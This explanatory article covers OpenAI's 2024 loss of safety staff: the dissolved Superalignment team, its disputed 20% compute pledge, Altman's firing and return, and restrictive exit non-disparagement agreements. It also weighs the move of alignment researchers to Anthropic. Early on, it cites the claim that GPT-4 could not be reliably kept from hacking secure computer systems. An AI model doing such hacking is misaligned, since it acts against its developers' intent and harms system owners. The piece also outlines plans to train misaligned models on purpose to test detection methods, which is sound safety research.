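# OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and the move of alignment researchers to Anthropic

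## OpenAI and Anthropic as employers of alignment researchers before May 2024

In 2024 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, lost about half of the staff who worked on long-term AI safety. It closed its Superalignment team, which it had set up less than a year earlier to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. It also drew heavy criticism for contracts that tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company. Several of those who left went to Anthropic, a rival developer that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. The events mattered most to researchers and engineers who choose jobs largely by their effect on catastrophic risk from AI, and to the people who advise them. Until then, many of these researchers and engineers had considered OpenAI one of the best places to work.

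### Alignment research and why it needs a frontier lab

Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) called a system misaligned if it does not reliably act in ways that promote human intentions and well-being, and argued that every advanced system then available was misaligned to some degree. For example, he wrote, OpenAI could not reliably keep GPT-4, its best model at the time, from hacking into secure computer systems, and the main reason not to worry was that GPT-4 was not very good at hacking.

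The standard alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers people prefer. The method's weakness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), is that it relies on people's ability to supervise the model. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a long program contains a flaw cannot reward the model for avoiding flaws, and the problem gets worse as the model's work becomes harder for the reviewer to understand.

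Much of the research on this problem has to happen at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The work requires repeated access to strong models and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI, for example, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then run it at scale. The team would first use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can check. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods detected them. Outsiders could try smaller versions of this work on freely downloadable models, but in 2023 those were much less capable than GPT-4.

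### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic the following year. According to Lazzaro's *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (2024), the founders feared that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), attributes the break to a disagreement with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Personal distrust also played a part. Amodei had compiled memos on Altman's conduct, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, later did. The New Yorker's reporters described the collected documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's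 *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). A researcher choosing between offers from the two companies in 2023 could have known that Anthropic's founders had split from OpenAI over safety, but the memos were not public until 2026.

Both companies presented themselves as careful but differed in emphasis. A job board popular with alignment-minded candidates described Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI as "an AI research and deployment company" with some roles in alignment and safety. Anthropic had also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake and can dismiss directors for failing the company's mission, though Lazzaro noted that it was unclear how this would work in practice. OpenAI had a similar, older arrangement in which a nonprofit controlled the commercial company. Altman had also signed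 a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside other societal-scale risks.

Not everyone in the field trusted Anthropic either. Oliver Habryka, who ran a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, wrote in 2023 that Anthropic's plan relied on faith in its leaders' character. Without that faith, he argued, the company was merely "adding another player to an AI arms race". Remmelt (2024) passed his criticism on to job seekers in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their careers and money.

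### OpenAI's appeal in 2023

OpenAI had the leading models and a record of alignment research. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models usable as chatbots. On 5 July 2023 the company announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured to date, to be used over four years. In an interview that month on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027.

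OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit. It called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told successful researchers who had never worked on it that this was the time to switch. It said it planned to share the results widely and help make other companies' models safe. Sutskever, a cofounder, was making alignment his core research focus, which gave candidates reason to expect that the work would have a sponsor at the top of the company.

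OpenAI's Superalignment taskforce was well received, with reservations. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", which he accepted as sincere. But he was deeply sceptical of the scientific plan, which he thought did nothing to make the hard parts of the alignment problem easier.

In May 2024, a week after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Salib wrote that a job at OpenAI was "hard to beat" for an engineer hoping to solve alignment. He thought it offered the best systems to study, strong colleagues and immense resources, and that an employee there would be well placed to raise the alarm if a dangerous system arrived. His essay argued that only a grave loss of confidence could explain why such people would give up such jobs. That argument depended on the jobs being very good, which is a reason to discount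 his praise somewhat. But career advisers, who were not making that argument, had come to a similar view a year earlier.

The evidence on pay is looser. Lazzaro reported packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers across the industry, not for alignment staff in particular. OpenAI also gave employees equity, and the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam said in court in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). That sum reflects years of growth in the company's value, so it is a poor guide to what a recruit could expect in 2023. Neither figure shows how OpenAI's offers compared with Anthropic's.

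### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board was part of the company's appeal to safety-minded people. Most directors of the controlling nonprofit had no financial stake in the business, and their first duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, machines at least as capable as people) would be safe. The board also had the power to fire the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

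Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. She described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Click2Houston, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). One episode concerned safety review. According to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified in a deposition that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

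Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. The signatures are a poor measure of trust in Altman, because the crisis had endangered a share sale at an $86 billion valuation, and even Sutskever, who had helped remove him, signed. During those days, Dario Amodei refused to negotiate a possible merger of Anthropic with OpenAI.

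Altman returned to what Fortune (2023) called "a more favorable board". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only member of the old board to stay. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In the staff message that OpenAI published, Altman celebrated that "we didn't lose a single employee". He also wrote that he and Sutskever were still discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI, so one of the Superalignment team's two leaders had no settled role.

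Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the change of directors had worried her at the time. The new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. People like her had a second reason for concern, whether or not the firing was justified. The board had used its strongest check on the company, the power to dismiss the chief executive, and the directors most concerned with safety had ended up leaving. The Decoder, citing Vox, quoted an unnamed insider who described trust in the company on safety as "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes".

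There is little evidence of how widely safety staff shared this view. Campbell testified for Musk two and a half years after the event, and she had stayed at OpenAI for about a year after it. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but its verdict on Musk's claims did not settle whether she was right to worry.

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors declared full confidence in Altman, gave him back a board seat,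 added three directors with backgrounds in philanthropy, law and consumer business, and created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. In May, Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as Reuters reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Altman told the court in 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

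The two sides contradict each other less than it seems. Toner had also denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work, in a post that Robison (2023) quoted. She complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, some of which concerned safety checks. A board can judge every current product acceptable and still conclude that it can no longer tell when one is not. WilmerHale's finding answers the charge that OpenAI was shipping dangerous products, but it does not resolve the directors' concern about relying on what Altman told them.

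### Career advice before May 2024

None of this led 80,000 Hours, the main career adviser in the field, to steer people away from OpenAI. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people choose careers for their effect on the world's largest problems. In June 2023 it published a review of working at a leading AI lab, with the overall recommendation "it's complicated". The case in favour was that a careful leading lab could do enormous good, that many roles there directly reduced risk, and that almost any role brought skills, contacts and prestige. For people early in their careers, 80,000 Hours considered these career benefits more important than the direct effect of the work.

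It weighed this against the harm of speeding up AI and the danger that employees absorb their colleagues' views without hearing a good argument for them. It advised anyone not enthusiastic about a lab as a force for good to avoid making large training runs more efficient, and to be wary of marketing and fundraising jobs. It also advised recruits to keep enough savings to be able to quit.

The organisation gave almost no guidance on the choice between companies. It said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and that the people it had consulted disagreed strongly about which was best. When a reader objected that the choice of lab was surely important and urged it to be more opinionated, it replied that a confident position would be useful but that it did not have one.

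The February 2024 statement came out of a dispute over the organisation's job board. Remmelt, a critic of all three labs, argued that safety research inside them did net harm. He thought researchers could not keep up with the growth of the models, their methods helped make products, and their presence let companies look responsible and recruit idealists. He also repeated a complaint he had sent privately nine months earlier, that the board listed jobs such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic under a banner calling its jobs "handpicked", with no warning about either company's record.

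Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 review, answered the same day. He rejected the claim that safety research at the labs was net harmful. He wrote that working in labs could be "the best career step for some of our readers", "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. He referred readers to the review for the full argument and to other pieces, including an interview that discussed OpenAI's past safety practices. Five days later his colleague Conor Barnes explained that links from the listings to the review had been lost by accident and were now restored. The organisation also withdrew one of the listings Remmelt had named, for a prompt engineer at Anthropic.

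Another participant, Derek Shiller, defended taking such jobs, arguing that insiders can watch what a lab does, influence colleagues over lunch and blow the whistle if the lab acts recklessly. Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux, and had some hope that employees' presence did net good if they really would speak out.

Three months after OpenAI's board crisis, 80,000 Hours' advice still distinguished between kinds of job but hardly between companies. The organization became more selective about OpenAI later.

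### Push and pull

Researchers may change employers because of a push away from the old one or a pull towards the new one. A researcher who leaves OpenAI because she no longer believes its promises is responding to a push. Wanting to work with a particular team at Anthropic, or expecting its shares to rise faster, is a pull, and can lead someone to leave OpenAI even if she was content there.

If the push from OpenAI was strong, people should have left for many destinations, including universities, nonprofits and government, and some should have left without a better offer. Candidates should have turned OpenAI down because of its conduct, and departures should have risen after the events in question. If the pull from Anthropic was strong, Anthropic should also have drawn people from companies without a comparable crisis, especially Google DeepMind, and the flow should have begun before May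 2024. Stated reasons are useful evidence but need some caution, since people who left may have legal or financial reasons to stay silent, and recruits have an incentive to praise their new employer.

The transfer ratio, a common summary figure, is the number of people who move from company A to company B divided by the number who move from B to A over the same period. If six people move from A to B and two move from B to A, the ratio is three. A high ratio can reflect dissatisfaction with A, the appeal of B, or both. It also depends on size, because a larger company has more people to lose. Comparing the ratio for OpenAI and Anthropic with the ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic helps separate these causes.

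What drew researchers to Anthropic can never be fully separated from what drove them away from OpenAI, because reputations are relative. When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue much the same work, Lazzaro saw this as a sign that a company's commitment to safety might begin to count in the competition for talent. If a candidate chose Anthropic that summer "for its safety culture", OpenAI's conduct may have accounted for much of that appeal.

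## The compute pledge and the end of the Superalignment team

Compute, the processing capacity needed to train and study AI models, was the most concrete thing OpenAI offered alignment researchers in 2023. Chips running alignment experiments cannot simultaneously train products or serve customers, so a promise of compute requires a company to give something up, which a promise to take safety seriously may not. Ten months after making the pledge, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, which was supposed to be the main beneficiary. People who knew the team's work said it had never received the promised chips.

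### The wording of the pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment "over the next four years". In a looser summary at the top of the page, OpenAI introduced the new team and its two leaders and, in the same sentence, dedicated the 20% "to this effort".

Jan Leike explained the phrase "secured to date" to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that August. The phrase covered all the compute OpenAI could then use and everything for which it had placed purchase orders, but not chips it ordered later. This limit was easy to miss. Wiblin told his audience that the project would get "20% of their computational resources", and Leike had used similar shorthand in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023): "20% of compute is not a small amount".

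One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its spending on more powerful models much faster than its spending on alignment, in which case the pledge would soon look small. Leike thought the pledge should instead be compared with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, and said the increase was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that".

The pledge's timetable was less clear than the base for the 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with the bulk arriving in the fourth.

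An example with invented figures shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and its fleet of chips then doubled every year. The percentages in brackets are alignment's share of the whole fleet in that year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
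| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (0.5%) | 14 (1.75%) | 20 |
| 20% of the whole fleet (the common misreading) | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |

Under the most generous of the three readings, alignment would get only about 5% of the compute OpenAI would run over the four years. Under the other two, it would get a little over 1%. If a recruit had heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" and expected 300 units, alignment would have received 80 at best and 20 at worst, and OpenAI could have said it kept its word under any of the readings.

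There was a reasonable case for holding most of the compute back. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing alignment methods was "really ready to just be run at scale", and he expected to need enormous amounts of compute only once the team had its automated alignment researcher. But nobody outside OpenAI can check a back-loaded promise until the period is nearly over, which here means July 2027.

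In 2023 the pledge persuaded some of the people it was aimed at. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, one reader responded to OpenAI's announcement by describing themselves as "the most hopeful I've been in a long time" and knew of no clearer sign that a major lab cared. Another said they were more likely to apply to companies that seemed responsible, and to work harder there for less pay, but were unsure how strong the effect was. These few comments show why a company competing for such people would want to make the promise, though not how many candidates felt this way.

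### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (shares they had already earned) or both. All six said the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It depended instead on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter.

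Between reviews, researchers at OpenAI could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The team still published some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

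The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, in which Sutskever had voted to fire Altman. The sixth said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former team member whom OpenAI had credited as a contributor to the original announcement, was closer to the majority's. *OpenAI #8* reports that he described changes of personnel and priorities after November.

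The timing matters because the two versions imply different faults. If the shortage followed the crisis, the most likely cause was the loss of the team's sponsor. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. They also said he played no part in directing the team after Thanksgiving, despite reports that he was still leading it remotely. If the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI had been recruiting with a pledge it had never budgeted for. Both versions may be partly right, since the shortage could have existed from the start and then worsened.

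Kahn's headline that OpenAI "never delivered" the compute goes somewhat further than his evidence. In May 2024 the company was ten months into a four-year period, and under the back-loaded reading a team with 2% was on schedule. Kahn also did not report how often managers refused other teams, so the refusals do not prove that managers singled out alignment. But according to his source, nobody told the team which reading applied, and that is much harder to excuse. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, the researchers needed to know that to plan their experiments.

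Two years later, The New Yorker's investigation of Altman reported that the team had received only 1% to 2% of compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The summary does not specify the total behind that percentage, and the choice of total matters. In the invented example, 2% of the July 2023 stock is 2 units, while 2% of the whole fleet after it has doubled is 4 units. Both are far below 20 units, though 4 is close to the 5 units a year that the middle reading required.

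The reported share also matches the first three years of the most lenient reading of the pledge, so it doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But that reading depends on a large delivery of compute in the fourth year, long after the end of the team that OpenAI had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem.

### The resignations and the closing of the team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly a decade. SecurityWeek reported that he was working on a new, personally meaningful project and that Jakub Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous", said he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and endorsed Altman and the other leaders by name. Hetzner (2024), in Fortune, took this praise to suggest that Sutskever was not leaving over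 safety.

A candidate who took Sutskever's statement at face value would have found nothing in it against OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of what he thought. Six months earlier he had helped remove Altman, the chief executive he was now praising, and according to Kahn he had never returned to work after Altman was reinstated.

Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that Leike posted only the words "I resigned" on 15 May. Two days later he explained his decision in a long thread. He had joined because he thought OpenAI "would be the best place in the world to do this research", but he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and the disagreement had reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes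 the thread's most widely repeated line: "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike's complaint about compute was more measured than the one Kahn's sources would make four days later. He wrote that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", and that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which made crucial research harder and harder to do. He closed by asking OpenAI's employees to act with a gravity that suited their work. He told them he believed they could change the company's culture and said he was counting on them.

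Leike was well placed to criticise OpenAI. He had run alignment there since 2021, had coauthored the pledge, and was giving up a senior post at the company he had thought the best place in the world for his work. He moved to Anthropic within the month, which gives a sceptic some reason to discount his criticism of a company that was about to become his competitor. But in September 2024 William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and spoke of the Superalignment team as "we", gave a Senate subcommittee much the same account (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He said that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, and that he had left because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

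News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out on 17 May, the day of Leike's thread. Kahn reported that the company told the team's remaining members, about 25 in all, that it was reassigning them to other groups. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), which drew on reporting by Wired, the team's work would continue within OpenAI's other research, and cofounder John Schulman would now lead research on the risks of more powerful models.

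OpenAI described the change as a deeper integration of alignment into its research teams and said that it had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team before the two resignations, while Leike was still leading it. This makes it more likely that the reorganisation was part of the disagreement and not only a result of it.

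A company can close a separate safety team without doing less safety work. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety and responsibility staff across the company. All three companies argued that safety work should happen throughout the company rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in leaders' decisions. The Superalignment team's experience partly undercuts the critics' argument, because it was a dedicated team with a public mandate and a cofounder at its head, and it still could not get the chips. But if a team like that lost its arguments over compute once its sponsor had gone, 25 people scattered among groups with other goals were unlikely to do better.

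### OpenAI's replies

Altman first responded by agreeing with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He said the company was committed to the work and promised a longer post. That post, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, appeared on Saturday 18 May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) described it as a response to Leike's criticism, and Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* printed the full text.

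The two men said OpenAI had called early for international governance of AGI, helped to pioneer tests for catastrophic risks, worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for matching safety measures to the risks of each new model. They accepted that future systems would need "an enormous amount of foundational work", and said it would be fine if meeting their safety standards delayed releases. They also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales".

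Kahn read the statement as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. That is a fair reading of its emphasis, although Altman and Brockman did list scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's research topics, among the hard problems still to solve. They did not mention the team or the compute pledge, and they did not dispute Leike's most specific complaint, that the team had struggled to get chips.

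OpenAI addressed the pledge only when Brian Schatz and four other US senators sent Altman a list of questions on 22 July 2024, in a letter published by Schatz's office (2024). They began by asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was spending. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had then secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period". It wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and not just to one team. It said it was still upholding the commitment, but gave no figure for the compute already spent and no schedule for the rest. Altman made the same point publicly.

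Many people in the field took this as a rewriting of history, but OpenAI had a better case than they allowed on whether the compute was promised to the team. The 2023 announcement dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and added that the company expected "many teams to contribute". While still at OpenAI, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", because his researchers might develop a method and another group might then spend most of the compute scaling it up. In his July 2023 interview with AXRP, he corrected himself mid-sentence, from compute for "this effort" to compute for "the effort of aligning superintelligence".

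The claim also fails because OpenAI originally promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, but in 2024 described the promise as one for AI safety, a much larger category. The 2023 announcement distinguished the two, describing the new team's work as "in addition to" OpenAI's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike made the same distinction when speaking to Wiblin, grouping fixes for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and monitoring for abuse with the ChatGPT product. If OpenAI counts that kind of work towards the 20%, it can meet the pledge partly with work it would have had to do anyway to sell a chatbot.

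OpenAI may have just been repeating the senators' term "AI safety". But the phrase "safety efforts happening across our company" and the word "always" were OpenAI's own. The reply also changed "four years" to "a multi-year period", which removed the only date by which anyone could have checked the pledge.

As of December 2026, the original four-year period has seven months left, so on the narrowest reading OpenAI has not yet broken its promise. Unless OpenAI publishes an account of the compute, which it has not done so far, outsiders will not be able to tell in July 2027 whether it kept the promise.

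### What a candidate could infer

A researcher considering an offer from OpenAI in the summer of 2024 had reason to trust the company's next promise of resources less, whether it had broken the pledge or only read it narrowly. If managers broke it, they had failed to keep a public promise for even a year, though it included a number and was made in the chief scientist's name. If they had held the narrow reading all along, they had let recruits believe the broad one while hiring them.

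A candidate can guard against a narrow reading of a compute pledge by asking for exact terms: how many chips, in which year, for which project, and who decides when a manager refuses. These terms help little if managers override them. Kahn's reporting describes some of both problems, since the team had no agreed measure of what it was owed and also had its specific requests refused.

A candidate also had to consider how badly Leike had misjudged the company. In August 2023 he told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that with a good plan the team could get even more compute than OpenAI had pledged. He took the pledge as proof that the company was serious because "nobody forced them to" make it, but this also meant that nobody could force OpenAI to keep it. Leike knew the managers and the budget and had helped write the pledge, so a candidate who had only been through a few interviews could hardly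 expect to judge such an assurance better than he had.

How much the refusals should have mattered to a researcher depended on their work. Leike's programme needed a lot of compute, so for someone hoping to join it, the refusals undermined the main reason to be at OpenAI. They mattered less to a researcher whose experiments ran on small models. The refusals were a reason against working at OpenAI, but they were not evidence of how much compute Anthropic gave its own alignment researchers. A candidate who counted them in Anthropic's favour was assuming that Anthropic's promises were better without having examined them.

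The natural way for a candidate to check any of this was to ask people who had worked on the team. But in the spring of 2024, former employees were afraid to criticise OpenAI because they believed it could take back their vested equity. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for the same reason.

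## OpenAI's exit agreements and what they kept from job candidates

For about five years, people who left OpenAI had to choose between equity they had already earned and the right to criticise the company. Those who kept the equity also promised to keep the agreement secret. A candidate who looked up former employees in 2023 would have found few complaints and could not have known that a contract might be the reason.

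### How the agreements worked

Much of the pay at OpenAI came as profit participation units, a form of equity in a privately held company. For many employees, the units were worth more than their salary. The units vested gradually, and most employees assumed that OpenAI could not take back vested units. To sell them, employees had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that OpenAI organised and for which it could choose the participants.

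The papers that new recruits signed required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. Few gave this much thought. Lawyers usually use the term for a waiver of legal claims, so even a recruit who read the papers closely could have assumed it meant nothing worse.

OpenAI gave leavers a much longer contract. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post of 30 May 2024, reproduced the main clauses. The signer promised "now and forever" to keep the terms confidential and to make no disparaging or derogatory statement about OpenAI "to any third party" in a manner "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all resulting damage to OpenAI.

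The signer also promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with "current or prospective employees". Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been subject to such an agreement, thought OpenAI meant this promise only to stop people from stealing its business relationships. Under the post's much broader reading, a cautious signer could have worried about telling a friend to turn down a job at OpenAI.

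OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the equity papers allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI replied that it required a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative said that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

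Most people signed the exit agreements. When one former employee refused and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead said he would be ineligible for future tender offers. This was nearly as bad for him, since units he could never sell were of little use, but it let OpenAI say truthfully that it had not taken anyone's equity. The founding documents of the company that held the equity let OpenAI decide who could sell and gave it "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero.

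### The Vox articles and the executives' signatures

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) made the agreements public in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. She had seen the contract, and reported that it bound people for life and that even acknowledging that it existed would breach it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, could talk about the agreement because he had refused to sign it. He wrote that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". As he understood the terms, refusing cost him what would probably have become a huge sum. He later gave a count of the safety colleagues who had left. A stated reason for leaving is more credible when someone has accepted a large loss to be free to give it, and few others who left OpenAI offered such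 evidence.

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the company's spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never clawed any back, and that a provision about possibly cancelling equity should never have been in its documents. He took the blame, said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

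Piper's second article, on 22 May, compared this apology with the documents. In a separation letter, OpenAI gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman himself had signed the holding company's founding documents on 10 April 2023, which contained several passages that let OpenAI cancel equity or block its sale. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

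The evidence against Altman's statement is suggestive but not conclusive, because chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers and he may not have read every page. Kwon could less easily claim to have missed the threat, because the letter with his name on it stated it in one plain sentence. He told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. If that is right, OpenAI knew of the problem for some weeks before Piper's first article and had not told the people it affected. It was still issuing papers with the clause on 29 April.

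The dispute over what Altman knew continued in April 2025, when Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, filed a declaration supporting Elon Musk's side in the lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement". This contradicts Altman's denial, though Markov was working for a competitor of OpenAI when he made the claim.

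Whatever Altman knew, OpenAI's point that it never took back any equity does little to answer the complaint. The threat was meant to get people to sign, and when nearly everyone signs, the company has no need to carry it out. Kokotajlo refused to sign, but he had no way of knowing in advance that OpenAI would not take his equity.

### The release of former staff

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Under these terms, Kokotajlo kept his units after all.

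A week later, outsiders still could not easily tell whom OpenAI had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the non-disparagement clause, but only five had publicly reported their release. The post invited everyone else who was free of the clause to say so, which would make it easier to notice who stayed silent. Its list included people who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments, and it argued that the public could hardly trust someone in such a role who was secretly bound not to criticise a leading company.

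Piper replied in the comments that she was confident the release was widespread. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before it, and many others, had told her they were now free, and nobody had contacted her to say they weren't. People who had left before 2019 did not reliably get the message but could write to the company for a release. She thought it unsurprising that most recipients had said nothing in public. One recipient explained that his message released him from non-disparagement but not from the promise of secrecy, so he had asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it.

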